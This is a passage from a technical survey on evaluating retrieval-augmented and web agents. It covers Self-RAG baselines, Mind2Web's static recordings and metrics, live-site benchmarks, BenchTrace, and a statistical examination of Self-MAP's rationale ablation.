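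Because Self-RAG learns to judge its text during training, it can run on a fixed test set. It needs only the questions and an unchanging collection of passages, with no resets or trial attempts, and the answer key is used only for the final scoring. This makes it a natural template for systems such as the web agent Self-MAP, which also has to work with recorded data. But Self-RAG is barely an agent itself, since its only action is to call the retriever and it doesn't write its own search query.

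### A baseline for search agents

*RAGLAB* (2024) repeated the comparison with newer models. It trained Llama 3 on the original project's data, once with the tokens and once without them, and tested both versions on 500 examples from each of ten benchmarks. The table shows results on five of the benchmarks. The model trained without tokens used standard RAG, and the model trained with them used Self-RAG set to retrieve every time.

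| Test | 8B, no tokens | 8B, Self-RAG | 70B, no tokens | 70B, Self-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 38.8 | 38.0 | 39.6 | 45.2 |
| HotpotQA | 28.2 | 23.0 | 33.8 | 40.6 |
| PubHealth | 66.2 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 79.4 |
| Biographies: factual accuracy | 83.7 | 70.6 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| ASQA, expected answers | 23.8 | 32.3 | 27.6 | 46.0 |

Self-RAG beat standard RAG on only three of the ten benchmarks with 8 billion parameters, but won on eight and tied on one with 70 billion. Larger models may be better at grading their own text, but *RAGLAB* also used a different fine-tuning method for the 70B model, so size isn't the only difference.

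The large model's advantage also depends on the scoring method. The table uses accuracy for the first three tests. Standard RAG does better on short factual questions under the F1 score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the expected ones. On PopQA, the 70B model scored 16.8 with Self-RAG and 39.0 with standard RAG. Self-RAG tends to answer in full sentences, and F1 penalises every extra word even if the sentence contains the right name.

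This matters for later comparisons, in which Self-RAG often does badly. In *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (2025), it averaged 12.4% exact matches on five question sets, against 24.3% for standard RAG. For an exact match, the whole answer must match the key, whereas the original Self-RAG paper accepted any answer that contained the right one. The 2025 paper also states that all systems used Qwen2.5-7B, but its list of resources gives an older Llama 2 version for Self-RAG. The score is therefore poor evidence about the value of reflection tokens.

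Search agents trained by reinforcement learning did much better in the same test, with one of them, Search-R1, reaching 32.8%. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the model alternates between thinking and writing search queries, and training rewards it only if the final answer is correct. *Search-R1* (2025), the original paper, reports an average of 43.1% on seven question sets with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 30.4% for standard RAG.

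Such agents have an advantage on questions that need several searches. An agent in *Process vs. Outcome Reward* was asked which of two films, *Il Coraggio* or *Shark Monroe*, has the director who died later. It first searched for the director of *Il Coraggio*, then for the director of *Shark Monroe* and the date of that director's death, and finally for the date of the other director's death. Self-RAG passes only the question and its previous sentence to the retriever, so it can't write a query for a missing fact, and grading the passages better doesn't help if none of them contains that fact.

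*DecoupleSearch* (2025) found a similar pattern with the official Self-RAG model. On TriviaQA, where one search is usually enough, Self-RAG gave exact-match answers to 53.6% of questions and the new search agent to 65.7%. On Bamboogle, which requires several steps, they did so for 8.9% and 42.3%. The search agent again used the newer Qwen model.

Self-RAG was still a strong baseline in 2026 for simple lookups when compared with similar models. In *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026) tested systems on filling in rare facts, such as where a little-known person studied. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters got 13.6% right from memory. Self-RAG, built on the same base model, got 54.2%, and RECOMP, which summarises retrieved passages before the model answers, got 37.1%.

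Alam and colleagues' method scored 58.6% with Llama 2 and needed no fine-tuning. It searches for several phrasings of a relation, such as "alma mater" for "educated at". It also uses the stronger model GPT-4o mini to summarise the evidence, which may account for some of its lead.

Newer papers on search agents tend to leave Self-RAG out of their comparisons. *SE-Search* (2026) compares its agent with nine others but not with Self-RAG, and *MetaRAG* (2026) uses only agents trained by reinforcement learning as baselines. *FrugalRAG* (2025) points to a practical reason, which is that Self-RAG needs detailed labels from a stronger model, while reinforcement learning can reduce the need for such supervision.

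Later work still judges intermediate steps, but often as part of the training signal. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train search agents to assess themselves. *Process vs. Outcome Reward* has GPT-4o try different next steps for a question, scores them by how well they lead to the correct answer, and trains a model to prefer the better step in each pair.

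The resulting agent averaged 34.4% exact matches after training on about 5,000 questions, slightly more than Search-R1 averaged after training on 90,000. Training the same model to imitate the better steps raised its average only from 22.0% to 23.9%. Self-RAG also learns by imitation, so this result suggests that its training method, and not just its age, may limit it on questions that take several searches.

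## Mind2Web: why a fixed recording gives no failed attempts to learn from

A fixed test set suits Self-RAG because looking up a passage doesn't change the collection. But a click on a website usually changes something, such as by opening a menu, loading another page or placing an order. Mind2Web, the benchmark on which Self-MAP builds, nevertheless tests web agents on saved pages. This makes tests easy to run and repeat, but it removes most of what an agent would need in order to learn from a failure as Reflexion does.

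### Recorded sessions and four scores

*Mind2Web* (Xiang Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,350 tasks on 137 popular websites. Workers hired through the crowdworking platform Amazon Mechanical Turk proposed realistic tasks and carried them out in a browser. At each step, the worker selected an element of the page, such as a button or a text box, and then whether to click, type or choose an option from a list. A recording tool saved the page and the action. The average task takes 7.3 actions, and the average page has 1,135 elements.

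The researchers then checked every recording, discarded 61 tasks and cut unnecessary steps from 187 others. So the recordings don't include human mistakes either, although a worker's detour might have shown where a wrong click leads.

In the test, the agent predicts one action at a time. At step $t$, it receives the task $q$, the saved page $s^*_t$ and the correct earlier actions, where the asterisk marks whatever comes from the recording:

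$$\hat{a}_t = \pi(q,\ s^*_t,\ a^*_1, \dots, a^*_{t-1}).$$

The agent's own earlier predictions don't appear in this formula, because nobody carries them out. Four metrics compare the predictions with the recording:

- **Element accuracy** is the share of steps at which the agent picks the recorded element or an accepted equivalent.
- **Operation F1** measures how closely the words of the predicted operation, including any typed text, match the recorded ones. If the worker typed "New York" and the agent predicts "type New York City", three of its four words are right and none is missing, which gives an F1 of 0.86.
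- **Step success** requires both the right element and the right operation.
- **Task success** requires every step of the task to succeed.

Suppose the task is to start a booking for two guests at the Hotel Aurora in Lisbon, an invented example with three steps.

| Step | Saved page | Recorded action | Agent's prediction | Step success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List of cities | Click "Lisbon" | Click "Lisbon" | yes |
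| 2 | Hotels in Lisbon | Click "Hotel Aurora" | Click "Aurora Garden Hotel" | no |
| 3 | Hotel Aurora | Select "2 guests" | Select "2 guests" | yes |

At step 3, the agent sees the right hotel's page and a history in which it clicked "Hotel Aurora". It gets credit for this last step without finding out about its mistake. Element accuracy and step success are both 67%, and task success is zero. Operation F1 is 100%, because the agent correctly predicted a click at step 2 and was wrong only about what to click.

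On a real website, the agent would have landed on the wrong hotel's page. It might have failed the whole task, or noticed the name and gone back. With a recording, the agent avoids the consequences of its mistakes but also has no chance to correct them.

Step success can be much higher than task success. The researchers' agent, MindAct, uses a small model to pick the 50 most promising elements and a larger model to choose among them. On new tasks from familiar websites, its best step success was 52.0%, but the same version completed only 5.2% of tasks. If each step had succeeded independently 52% of the time, a task of average length would have succeeded less than 1% of the time. The actual figure is higher because some tasks are short or easy.

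### What a wrong prediction leaves behind

Yang Deng and colleagues say Self-MAP collects no incorrect trajectories because the evaluation is static and the context is too short to fit full web pages. The first reason covers several separate problems.

The most basic problem is that the recording doesn't include the page that the wrong click would have opened. In the mug run, the failed trajectory contained the lamp's location because the game responded to the agent's commands. In the hotel example, the agent's mistake produces no observation. A model asked to reflect on it would have only the list of hotels, the wrong choice and perhaps the information that it was wrong. Mind2Web includes the network traffic of each session, and Xiang Deng and colleagues suggest that this might allow some replay and exploration. But the traffic consists of what the worker's browser requested and received,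 so a page the worker never requested would usually still be missing.

Mind2Web also scores only one prediction per step, so the agent gets no second attempt. A harness could easily show it the list of hotels again, since a saved page doesn't change, but a second prediction would be informative only if the agent had learned something from the first.

In a recording, the only built-in sign of failure is that the agent's prediction differs from the worker's action. Telling the agent this during the test would use the answer key as an oracle label, and each "wrong" would rule out one of the listed elements, as in a multiple-choice question.

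Page length is a more practical obstacle. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) reports that the code for a page averages about 91,000 to 129,000 tokens, depending on the part of the dataset. A failed attempt of seven steps would add well over half a million tokens to the prompt. MindAct's filter shortens the pages, but it loses the correct element in 11% to 15% of steps, and a reflection can't point to an element the filter has removed.

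Screenshots make this problem much smaller. A page takes about 4,200 to 4,700 tokens as an image, so seven steps would need roughly 30,000. An agent that can read images could review a whole attempt, but it would still not see where a wrong click leads.

### When the recording calls a good action wrong

Many web tasks have more than one solution. A user can find the Hotel Aurora through a search box, a map or a list, but the recording contains only the route one worker took. Xiang Deng and colleagues accept equivalent elements on the same page but acknowledge that the benchmark can still count a valid alternative route as a failure.

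Zheng and colleagues scored agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks against the recordings, then ran them on the live websites, where a person judged whether the agent had completed the task. The researchers updated old travel dates and replaced tasks that were no longer possible. Their agent, SeeAct, uses GPT-4V to describe the next action from a screenshot and must then match this description to an element on the page. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

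| Agent | Recording, no wrong step | Recording, at most one wrong step | Live website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned on Mind2Web | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with a person matching the element | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

SeeAct completed about 34 tasks on the live websites but only 3 when judged against the recordings. Zheng and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to tasks having more than one valid route. Part of it may also arise because an agent on a live site can go back after a mistake. In one of their examples, GPT-4V identified a phone number in the wrong format and described how to correct it.

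Scoring agents against the recordings even ranked them in the wrong order. Flan-T5 beat SeeAct on the recordings but came last on the live sites, probably because fine-tuning had taught it to imitate the workers' habits, which helps only when agents are scored on matching them.

Some of the mismatches are trivial. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that its agent clicks on a text box before typing, which Mind2Web counts as an error because the benchmark's correct action is to type immediately. The benchmark also penalises the agent for selecting an element that does the same thing as the correct one but sits deeper in the page's code.

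Disagreement with the recording is therefore a poor reason to trigger reflection. If the agent's action was fine, a model asked to explain the failure has to invent a fault, and that lesson could discourage good behaviour. Reflexion's programming agent faced a similar risk when tests it had written rejected correct programs.

### Mistakes on the training tasks

Despite these obstacles, researchers can still use some errors. Mind2Web has 1,009 training tasks with about 7,800 recorded steps, and researchers may use the answers to these freely. They could have a model predict each action, collect the predictions that differ from the recording, and ask for an explanation of why the recorded action was better. A model that failed as often as GPT-4 did on new tasks would make about 5,000 wrong predictions. Researchers could add the explanations to a memory or a fine-tuning set without revealing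 any test answers.

In the hotel example, such an explanation might be that the agent should compare full names when a list contains similar ones. This lesson is useful on other websites, and the model can work it out without seeing the wrong hotel's page. A mistake about what an unlabelled icon does would be much harder to explain, because the evidence would be on the missing page.

The infeasibility argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. A fixed recording can't show the consequences of a wrong action, and its answer key can't guide the agent on test tasks. But a researcher can collect wrong predictions from training data. Yang Deng and colleagues could have done so, since their version of the benchmark includes 600 training conversations. They would have had to filter out cases where the model had chosen another valid route.

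### Agent Workflow Memory: keeping only what worked

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces AWM, a system that learns on Mind2Web in a different way, by finding routines that recur across tasks and storing them as workflows. Each workflow has a short description and a series of steps. Each step records the state of the page, a reason for the next action and the action itself. The model replaces details with placeholders, so a workflow for buying "dry cat food" becomes one for buying any product. AWM later served as a baseline for ReasoningBank.

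AWM has two settings:

- **Offline**, the model reads all the training recordings for a website and extracts workflows from them. The agent then uses the same workflows for every test task.
- **Online**, the memory starts empty and the agent works through the test tasks one after another. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded. If so, the harness adds its workflows to the memory for later tasks, and if not, the attempt adds nothing.

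The agent doesn't learn from failure in either setting, because the offline recordings contain only successes and the online setting leaves out attempts that the judge rejects. The judge does solve the leaked-answer problem, because it works without the answer key.

With GPT-4, step success on new tasks rose from 36.2% for MindAct to 45.1% with offline workflows and 43.6% with online ones. On new websites, it rose from 30.1% to 33.9% with online workflows. On entirely new domains, online workflows reached 35.5%, which is 9.1 points above the 26.4% that the Mind2Web paper gives for MindAct with GPT-4. Wang and colleagues report a gain of 16.9 points because their baseline is 18.6%, the score that the Mind2Web paper gives for GPT-3.5. Task success stayed below 5% in every case.

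Most of the improvement seems to come from having relevant examples at all. Wang and colleagues also tried a simple rule that removes duplicate recordings and invalid steps without having a model rewrite anything. This rule raised step success on new tasks to 43.4%, only 1.7 points below the result with model-written workflows.

The online setting has another weakness on saved pages, because after a wrong prediction the trajectory continues with the page that the correct action opened. In the hotel example, a judge would see the agent choose two guests on the right hotel's page and might well conclude that it had succeeded. A workflow based on this attempt could then include the wrong click. Wang and colleagues find that incorrect workflows can hurt the online agent's performance.

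WebArena's working copies of websites don't have this problem, because they respond to what the agent does. There, AWM completed 35.5% of tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent without human-written instructions for these sites. The simple rule did just as well, at 35.6%.

### Testing on live websites

The most direct way to get real failures is to let the agent use real websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined 650 Mind2Web tasks for this purpose and found that 47% had become invalid or had outdated recordings. They built Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites.

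Xue and colleagues' automatic judge, WebJudge, first lists the requirements of a task, such as a location or a price limit. It then selects the relevant screenshots and uses them to check whether the agent met those requirements. With OpenAI's o4-mini, its verdicts matched those of human judges 85.7% of the time. It doesn't need a recorded route, so an agent can take any path to the goal. Xue and colleagues suggest using the verdicts for reflection and reinforcement learning but did not test this.

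In the original human evaluation, OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other four agents completed about 30%. Operator often rechecked the requirements and added filters it had missed, a kind of recovery that can't be measured on saved pages.

Scores have risen a lot since then, but the current rankings depend on who runs the test. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* ranks Browser Use Cloud first with 97.0%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 93.0% and ABP, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, with 90.5%. In December 2026, the research institute Ai2 released its own open web agents (Wiggers, *Introducing MolmoWeb 2*, 2026). The largest version reached 75.3%, ahead of GLM-5.3-Flash with 70.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 65.8%, according to Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026).

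Claude Opus 4.6 thus has two reported scores, 90.5% and 65.8%. The harness and the judge may each explain part of the difference. The comparison with MolmoWeb 2 used GPT-6 Luna as the judge. According to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, scores can depend heavily on whether people, WebJudge or a custom judge evaluated the attempts. OSU NLP, which maintains the official leaderboard, asks developers to use o4-mini for automatic evaluation. A ranking that mixes these results is unreliable, although the general progress since 2025 is clear.

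Live websites also let agents train on failures. MolmoWeb 2 improved through reinforcement learning on real sites, where a judge model scored each complete attempt, according to Le Fil IA. The agent could therefore learn from the effects of its own clicks, which it couldn't do by imitating recordings.

But a live site can't be reset like the household game. If an agent books the wrong room, a second attempt doesn't cancel the first booking. Zheng and colleagues avoided tasks that required a login, and they had a person watch for actions such as placing an order. Websites also change, so an agent that does better a month later may have faced a slightly different task.

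### Predicting the missing page

A model could instead predict what a click would do. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4V could sometimes describe the effect of pressing a button and use that to plan several actions ahead. In the hotel example, a model might predict that clicking "Aurora Garden Hotel" would open a page for a different hotel, and reject the click.

This requires no live website, but the prediction can be wrong in the same way as the action. An agent that mistakes one hotel for the other may also predict that the click leads to the right page. A separate model trained on real page changes could add information the agent lacks. Mind2Web contains thousands of such changes, but they all follow from correct actions, so a model trained only on them would have to guess most about the results of wrong actions, where its predictions would be most useful to the agent.

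### BenchTrace: returning to the moment before a mistake

BenchTrace, the May 2026 benchmark on which Reflexion made little difference in ALFWorld, combines recordings with interactive environments. Huang and colleagues collected 1,821 recorded attempts by agents rather than people, and kept the failures. The attempts come from six kinds of task: Jericho text adventures, ALFWorld, the grid world BabyAI, simulated science experiments, shopping for several products, and planning group trips. Two language models marked the steps where each attempt went wrong and explained why, and a person settled disagreements about the most serious failures.

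In each test, the agent studies one recorded failure and up to nine recordings without that type of failure. It then continues from just before a similar mistake, in the same recording or another one, and a rule checks whether it makes the mistake again. The failure avoidance rate is the share of cases in which it does not:

$$\mathrm{FAR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the agent avoids the failure}}{\text{all test cases}}.$$

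For a single-step mistake, the rule checks whether the agent receives the same observation as in the recorded failure. For longer failures, such as walking in circles, it measures how much the observations overlap. The rule was right in 81.8% of a sample of 132 cases on which a person and a language model agreed.

The benchmark has 3,564 test cases. The table shows avoidance rates with Qwen3-32B for ReAct, which learns nothing from the recordings, for Reflexion, and for the best of the six learning methods tested.

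| Task | ReAct | Reflexion | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jericho | 30.1% | 31.9% | 43.1% (ReMem) |
| ALFWorld | 15.4% | 16.1% | 28.5% (MemRL) |
| BabyAI | 24.0% | 24.5% | 40.5% (retrieval of similar episodes) |
| Science experiments | 51.2% | 57.9% | 64.5% (EvoTest) |
| Shopping | 57.8% | 53.7% | 61.2% (MemRL) |
| Travel planning | 33.6% | 35.9% | 39.5% (ReMem) |

ReAct works much like a plain retry, so its rates show how often an agent avoids a mistake without any lesson. Reflexion improved on those rates by more than three points only in the science experiments, and it did worse in shopping. The stronger methods manage their memories more actively. ReMem reasons about which memories to keep, MemRL learns which ones to retrieve, and EvoTest also rewrites the agent's instructions.

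Avoiding a known mistake doesn't guarantee success. In BabyAI, the agent that retrieved similar episodes avoided known mistakes most often but completed 8.9% of tasks. With ReMem, the agent avoided the known mistake in 14.6% of cases but completed 33.5% of tasks. An agent can avoid one mistake and make another, or repeat a mistake and still recover.

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents forget lessons as they study more recordings. In Jericho, EvoTest avoided mistakes from a recording 48.1% of the time after studying only that recording, but 16.7% of the time after studying nine more. But ReAct's rate also fell, from 23.3% to 8.3%, although it has no memory. The test cases after ten recordings were evidently harder, or too few to give a stable rate, so forgetting can explain only part of EvoTest's drop.

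The evidence that some lessons are too specific is more convincing. In a detective game from Jericho, one agent noted that it should visit the mayor's home before the restaurant, where it had died. Another noted that it should examine any object a character gives it, a lesson that also applies to other games. When the lesson came from a single recording of a different game, all six learning methods made less progress than ReAct.

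BenchTrace can test all this because its environments respond to the agent's actions after the restart. Mind2Web can also start an agent at the list of hotels, but its recording doesn't show what would happen if the agent clicked on the wrong one. Huang and colleagues leave web browsing for future work.

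## Self-MAP: reasons for past actions in place of lessons from mistakes

Self-MAP (self-reflective memory-augmented planning) is a web agent that Yang Deng and colleagues built in 2024. It has a language model explain correct actions from recorded sessions, then reads these explanations before choosing its next action. One experiment removes only the explanations, which gives a direct but rough measure of how much they help.

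### Conversations made from recordings

Self-MAP follows instructions that arrive one after another. In one example, a user on eBay asks for new laptops, then for a price between $400 and $500, then for free shipping, and finally for an Xbox console. Some follow-ups, such as a request for "the most popular one", make sense only with what came before.

Deng and colleagues created a benchmark for this, MT-Mind2Web (Multi-Turn Mind2Web), by reworking Mind2Web's recordings:

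1. They grouped tasks on the same website that were about the same thing or had the same purpose, such as booking tickets.
2. ChatGPT split long recordings into parts of about four actions or fewer. Human annotators checked the splits and accepted 98.5% of them.
3. The researchers reworded the instructions the way people talk, using words like "one" for things already mentioned and leaving out repeated details.

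This produced 720 conversations with about five instructions each. A turn consists of one instruction and the actions that carry it out, about three on average. The researchers used 600 conversations for training and divided the rest into three test sets: new tasks on familiar websites (34 conversations with 191 turns), new websites (42 with 218) and new subdomains, or types of website missing from the training data (44 with 216).

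The researchers made these conversations by joining tasks that workers had carried out separately, so no user ever held one. A follow-up therefore never responds to something an agent did, as "no, the other one" would.

### From stored steps to the next action

Deng and colleagues say they did not collect incorrect trajectories because their evaluation was static and context was limited. They capped the input to the action-choosing model at 2,048 tokens, far too few for a page's full code.

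Self-MAP looks back at correct steps instead. Each step of the conversation so far goes into a memory as

$$M = (q, A, E, a),$$

where $q$ is the user's instruction, $A$ the actions already taken in that turn, $E$ the page and $a$ the recorded action. To choose the next action, the harness goes through the following steps:

1. It turns the current instruction and the actions already taken for it into a vector $u$, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. Each stored step has such a vector $v$ too. The harness retrieves the three steps with the highest cosine similarity, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$.
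2. As in MindAct, a small ranking model reduces each page $E$ to the 50 elements that seem most relevant, which gives a much shorter version $e$.
3. GPT-3.5 writes a rationale $r$ of at most 100 tokens for each of the three recorded actions.
4. Flan-T5, an open language model that the researchers fine-tuned for this task, receives the current instruction, the actions already taken, the shortened current page and the three prepared memories. It then writes the element to use and the operation to carry out.

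A prepared memory consists of $(q, e, a, r)$. It leaves out the earlier actions $A$ because the agent usually did better without them.

Flan-T5 learns to predict actions from an input that contains GPT-3.5's rationales, but it doesn't learn to write rationales. The memory is empty at the first step of a conversation, so the rationales can affect only later steps.

### What the rationales contain

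The prompt for these post-hoc rationales contains an instruction to explain in one sentence how the action follows from the page and the user's request, along with two worked examples. In one, a user wants to rent a minivan in Brooklyn, the location is already filled in, and the recorded action is a click on the pick-up date. The sample rationale is that choosing a date is the logical next step after choosing a location. This reasoning could be useful on other rental sites.

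Other rationales add little. In the eBay conversation, GPT-3.5 generated the rationale that the agent typed "laptop" because the user wanted laptops and the page has a search field, but the stored step already contains both facts.

The rationale for the next click, on the search button, includes the fact that "laptop" had already been entered. The harness had removed this fact from the prepared memory along with the earlier actions. So a rationale can also help by restoring a relevant detail, even if its reasoning is trivial.

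GPT-3.5 sees the code of only the correct element, so it can't compare the recorded action with the alternatives. It also performed very poorly when Deng and colleagues had it choose actions without fine-tuning, picking the right element in only 4.0% to 6.7% of cases and completing 1.0% to 1.7% of turns. Its rationales therefore explain decisions that it could seldom have made itself. They may still be useful, because explaining a known action is easier than finding it, but their fluency is weak evidence of how well GPT-3.5 understands the task.

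Sometimes the correct element is missing from the page code that GPT-3.5 would receive. The data description, *MT-Mind2Web Dataset*, gives one possible cause: the cleaned version of a page may lack the element that the worker used, although the raw version always contains it. The harness then inserts a stock rationale that no option on the page is suitable. This may justify an answer of "none of the above", but it misrepresents the original decision, because the worker did find a suitable element, which data preparation later removed.

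### A history without mistakes

The rationales don't reveal the answer to the current step, because each explains an action from earlier in the conversation. In the eBay example, the agent's memories show how laptops were searched for in the recorded session, but the agent still has to work out how to start the search for an Xbox.

But the rationales depend on a correct history. Self-MAP's memory contains recorded actions, as the history does in other Mind2Web tests, so GPT-3.5 never has to explain a mistake.

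On a live website, the memory would contain the agent's own actions. If the agent had typed "laptop" into the wrong field, GPT-3.5 would probably still produce a plausible reason for doing so, and the agent could then follow the bad example with more confidence. Self-MAP has no evaluator to keep such a step out of the memory. MT-Mind2Web can't measure how much harm this would do.

Newer benchmarks remove this protection. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five current models in a running browser on 181 tasks in which the user changes the request midway. For example, a user first rules out overnight flights, then accepts them if daytime flights cost over $150 more. The agents had to continue from the state their own actions had produced. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest success rate, at 43.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 36.5%, so changing instructions are still difficult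 even for models much stronger than Flan-T5.

### Self-MAP against simpler memories

The main measure on MT-Mind2Web is turn success, which requires every step of a turn to be correct. The table compares Self-MAP with two versions of MindAct, the agent from the original Mind2Web experiments. One version receives the whole conversation history, and the other always receives the first three turns. Deng and colleagues ran each agent with Flan-T5 base and Flan-T5 large.

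| Agent | New tasks | New websites | New subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct, whole conversation (base) | 14.2% | 15.2% | 15.7% |
| MindAct, first three turns (base) | 18.4% | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| Self-MAP (base) | 24.7% | 18.2% | 20.8% |
| MindAct, whole conversation (large) | 26.0% | 12.4% | 21.8% |
| MindAct, first three turns (large) | 26.4% | 15.2% | 21.4% |
| Self-MAP (large) | 26.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

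With the base model, Self-MAP beat the best alternative by 6.3, 2.9 and 3.1 points. With the large model, its lead shrank to 0.2 points on new tasks and 0.5 on new websites, but was 3.6 points on new subdomains. MindAct chose the right element slightly more often than Self-MAP on new tasks (59.0% against 58.1%). On new websites, Self-MAP completed fewer turns with the large model than with the base model.

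Perhaps the larger model can infer some of what the memories and rationales provide, or perhaps these differences are due to chance. Deng and colleagues tested the individual parts of Self-MAP only with the base model, so their results don't show whether rationales help the larger one.

Another competing agent had GPT-3.5 rewrite each instruction so that it made sense without the conversation. This lowered MindAct's turn success in five of six comparisons. In the eBay example, GPT-3.5 carried the price range and free shipping over to the search for an Xbox, although the user hadn't asked for that. But in *DynaRev*, rewriting improved results for newer models as long as the browser kept its current state. The quality of the model that writes the extra text evidently matters, and a better model than GPT-3.5 might also write more useful rationales.

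### What happens without the rationales

The ablation removes or replaces one part of Self-MAP at a time. Each cell gives element accuracy (the share of steps with the right element), then turn success.

| Version | New tasks | New websites | New subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 56.2 / 24.7 | 48.3 / 18.2 | 46.4 / 20.8 |
| No rationales | 52.1 / 23.2 | 48.9 / 18.1 | 46.3 / 17.8 |
| No page simplification | 50.5 / 20.7 | 44.9 / 16.6 | 42.3 / 15.9 |
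| Conversation in order, no retrieval | 52.6 / 21.6 | 46.9 / 17.2 | 44.8 / 17.8 |
| Multiple choice instead of written actions | 51.7 / 22.2 | 43.1 / 15.5 | 44.8 / 17.7 |

Without rationales, turn success fell by 1.5 points on new tasks, 0.1 on new websites and 3.0 on new subdomains. Element accuracy fell by 4.1 points on new tasks, rose by 0.6 on new websites and hardly changed on new subdomains.

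Deng and colleagues conclude that rationales help most with new tasks and generalise less well than the other parts. The element accuracy results support this, but turn success, their main measure, fell most on new subdomains. The two can differ because turn success depends on where the errors occur. If an agent corrects one of two wrong steps in a turn, element accuracy rises but the turn still fails.

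Page simplification mattered more on all three test sets, with turn success falling by 4.0, 1.6 and 4.9 points without it. This is probably because irrelevant page elements take up space in the short input, leaving less room for useful memories. Self-MAP's scores rose as the number of retrieved steps increased to three, then stopped improving and fell on some test sets. *From Context to Action* (2024) similarly warns that a longer history can add irrelevant information and make it harder for a web agent to cope with unfamiliar sites. Rationales also leave less room for other content, since three of them can take up about 300 of the 2,048 input tokens.

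Without the rationales, Self-MAP kept most of its lead over simpler agents on new tasks and new websites but lost nearly all of it on new subdomains. Its lead over the best alternative fell from 6.3 points to 4.8 on new tasks, from 2.9 to 2.8 on new websites, and from 3.1 to 0.1 on new subdomains.

The paper's case study can't show whether the explanations helped. When asked for the Xbox, Self-MAP correctly typed the name into the search field, while the competing agent Synapse clicked the search button without entering anything. Deng and colleagues credit the combination of retrieval and reflection. But one of the retrieved steps was an example of typing "laptop" into the same field, so Self-MAP could have imitated that step without using any explanation.

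### How much could be chance

A test set is a sample of the turns that an agent might face, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a score $p$ based on $n$ independent pass-or-fail results. For Self-MAP's turn success on new tasks, it gives

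$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.247 \times 0.753}{191}} \approx 0.031,$$

or about 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 19% to 31%.

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If the version without rationales had faced a separate sample of 191 turns, the standard error of the difference would be

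$$\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{with}}^2 + \mathrm{SE}_{\text{without}}^2} \approx 0.044.$$

The observed drop of 1.5 points is only about a third of that. On new subdomains, the drop was 3.0 points, with a standard error of 3.8. Across all 625 test turns, the average drop was about 1.5 points, with a standard error of 2.3. The data are therefore compatible with no benefit or with a benefit of several points.

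Even these figures are probably too optimistic, because they treat every turn as independent. Turns in the same conversation share a website and often a topic, so an agent that struggles with one may well struggle with the next. Miller found that accounting for such clusters made the standard error up to three times as large on a reading test with several questions per passage. If all the turns in a conversation succeeded or failed together, the 191 turns would provide only as much information as 34 conversations, and the standard error of the 24.7% would be 7.4 points. The true standard error should lie between 3 and 7 points.

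Deng and colleagues average the results within each task and then across tasks, and in their dataset a task is a whole conversation. A turn in a short conversation therefore counts for more than one in a long conversation. This averaging also explains why 24.7% doesn't correspond to a whole number of turns, since 47 of 191 is 24.6% and 48 is 25.1%.

### What a paired comparison would add

Both versions of Self-MAP were tested on the same turns, so a paired comparison can measure the difference between them more precisely. Turns that are easy for both versions or too hard for both don't help to tell them apart. A paired comparison uses the difference on each turn, which removes this shared variation in difficulty.

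Let $b$ be the number of turns that only the version with rationales completes, and $c$ the number that only the version without them completes. If every turn counts equally, the difference in turn success is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The drop of 1.5 points on new tasks amounts to about three turns. The rationales could have corrected four turns and caused an error in one, which would give a standard error of 1.2 points, or corrected 23 and caused errors in 20, which would give 3.4 points. The published averages fit both cases.

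Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is often about as large as the ordinary standard error of one score. Here that would be about 3 points instead of 4.4, which is still twice the size of the drop. Two versions of the same agent may agree more often than two unrelated models, which would make the comparison more precise.

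But even in the most favourable case, where the rationales corrected three turns and made none wrong, the difference would not be convincing. If the rationales had no effect, each of those turns would be equally likely to favour either version, so all three would favour the same version a quarter of the time.

The result on new subdomains is more likely to hold up, because the drop there corresponds to six or seven turns. But the strength of that evidence depends heavily on how often the two versions disagreed. A split of six to zero would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, while a split of eight to two, which is also a difference of six, would occur 11% of the time.

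To find out, a researcher needs the result of every turn for both versions and the conversation each turn belongs to, so the analysis can also account for clusters. The dataset labels every conversation and turn, so the results would be easy to match. The *Self-MAP* code has a separate switch for the rationales, so others could repeat the experiment and save these results.

### Variation between training runs

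The code uses the same switches for fine-tuning and testing, which suggests that Deng and colleagues trained a separate Flan-T5 for each version. If so, the versions also differ because of randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. Pairing the turns doesn't remove this variation, and measuring it requires several training runs of each version. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) do this for newer agents on Mind2Web in *Why Generate a Click?* and report averages over three runs, whereas Deng and colleagues give a single figure for each version.

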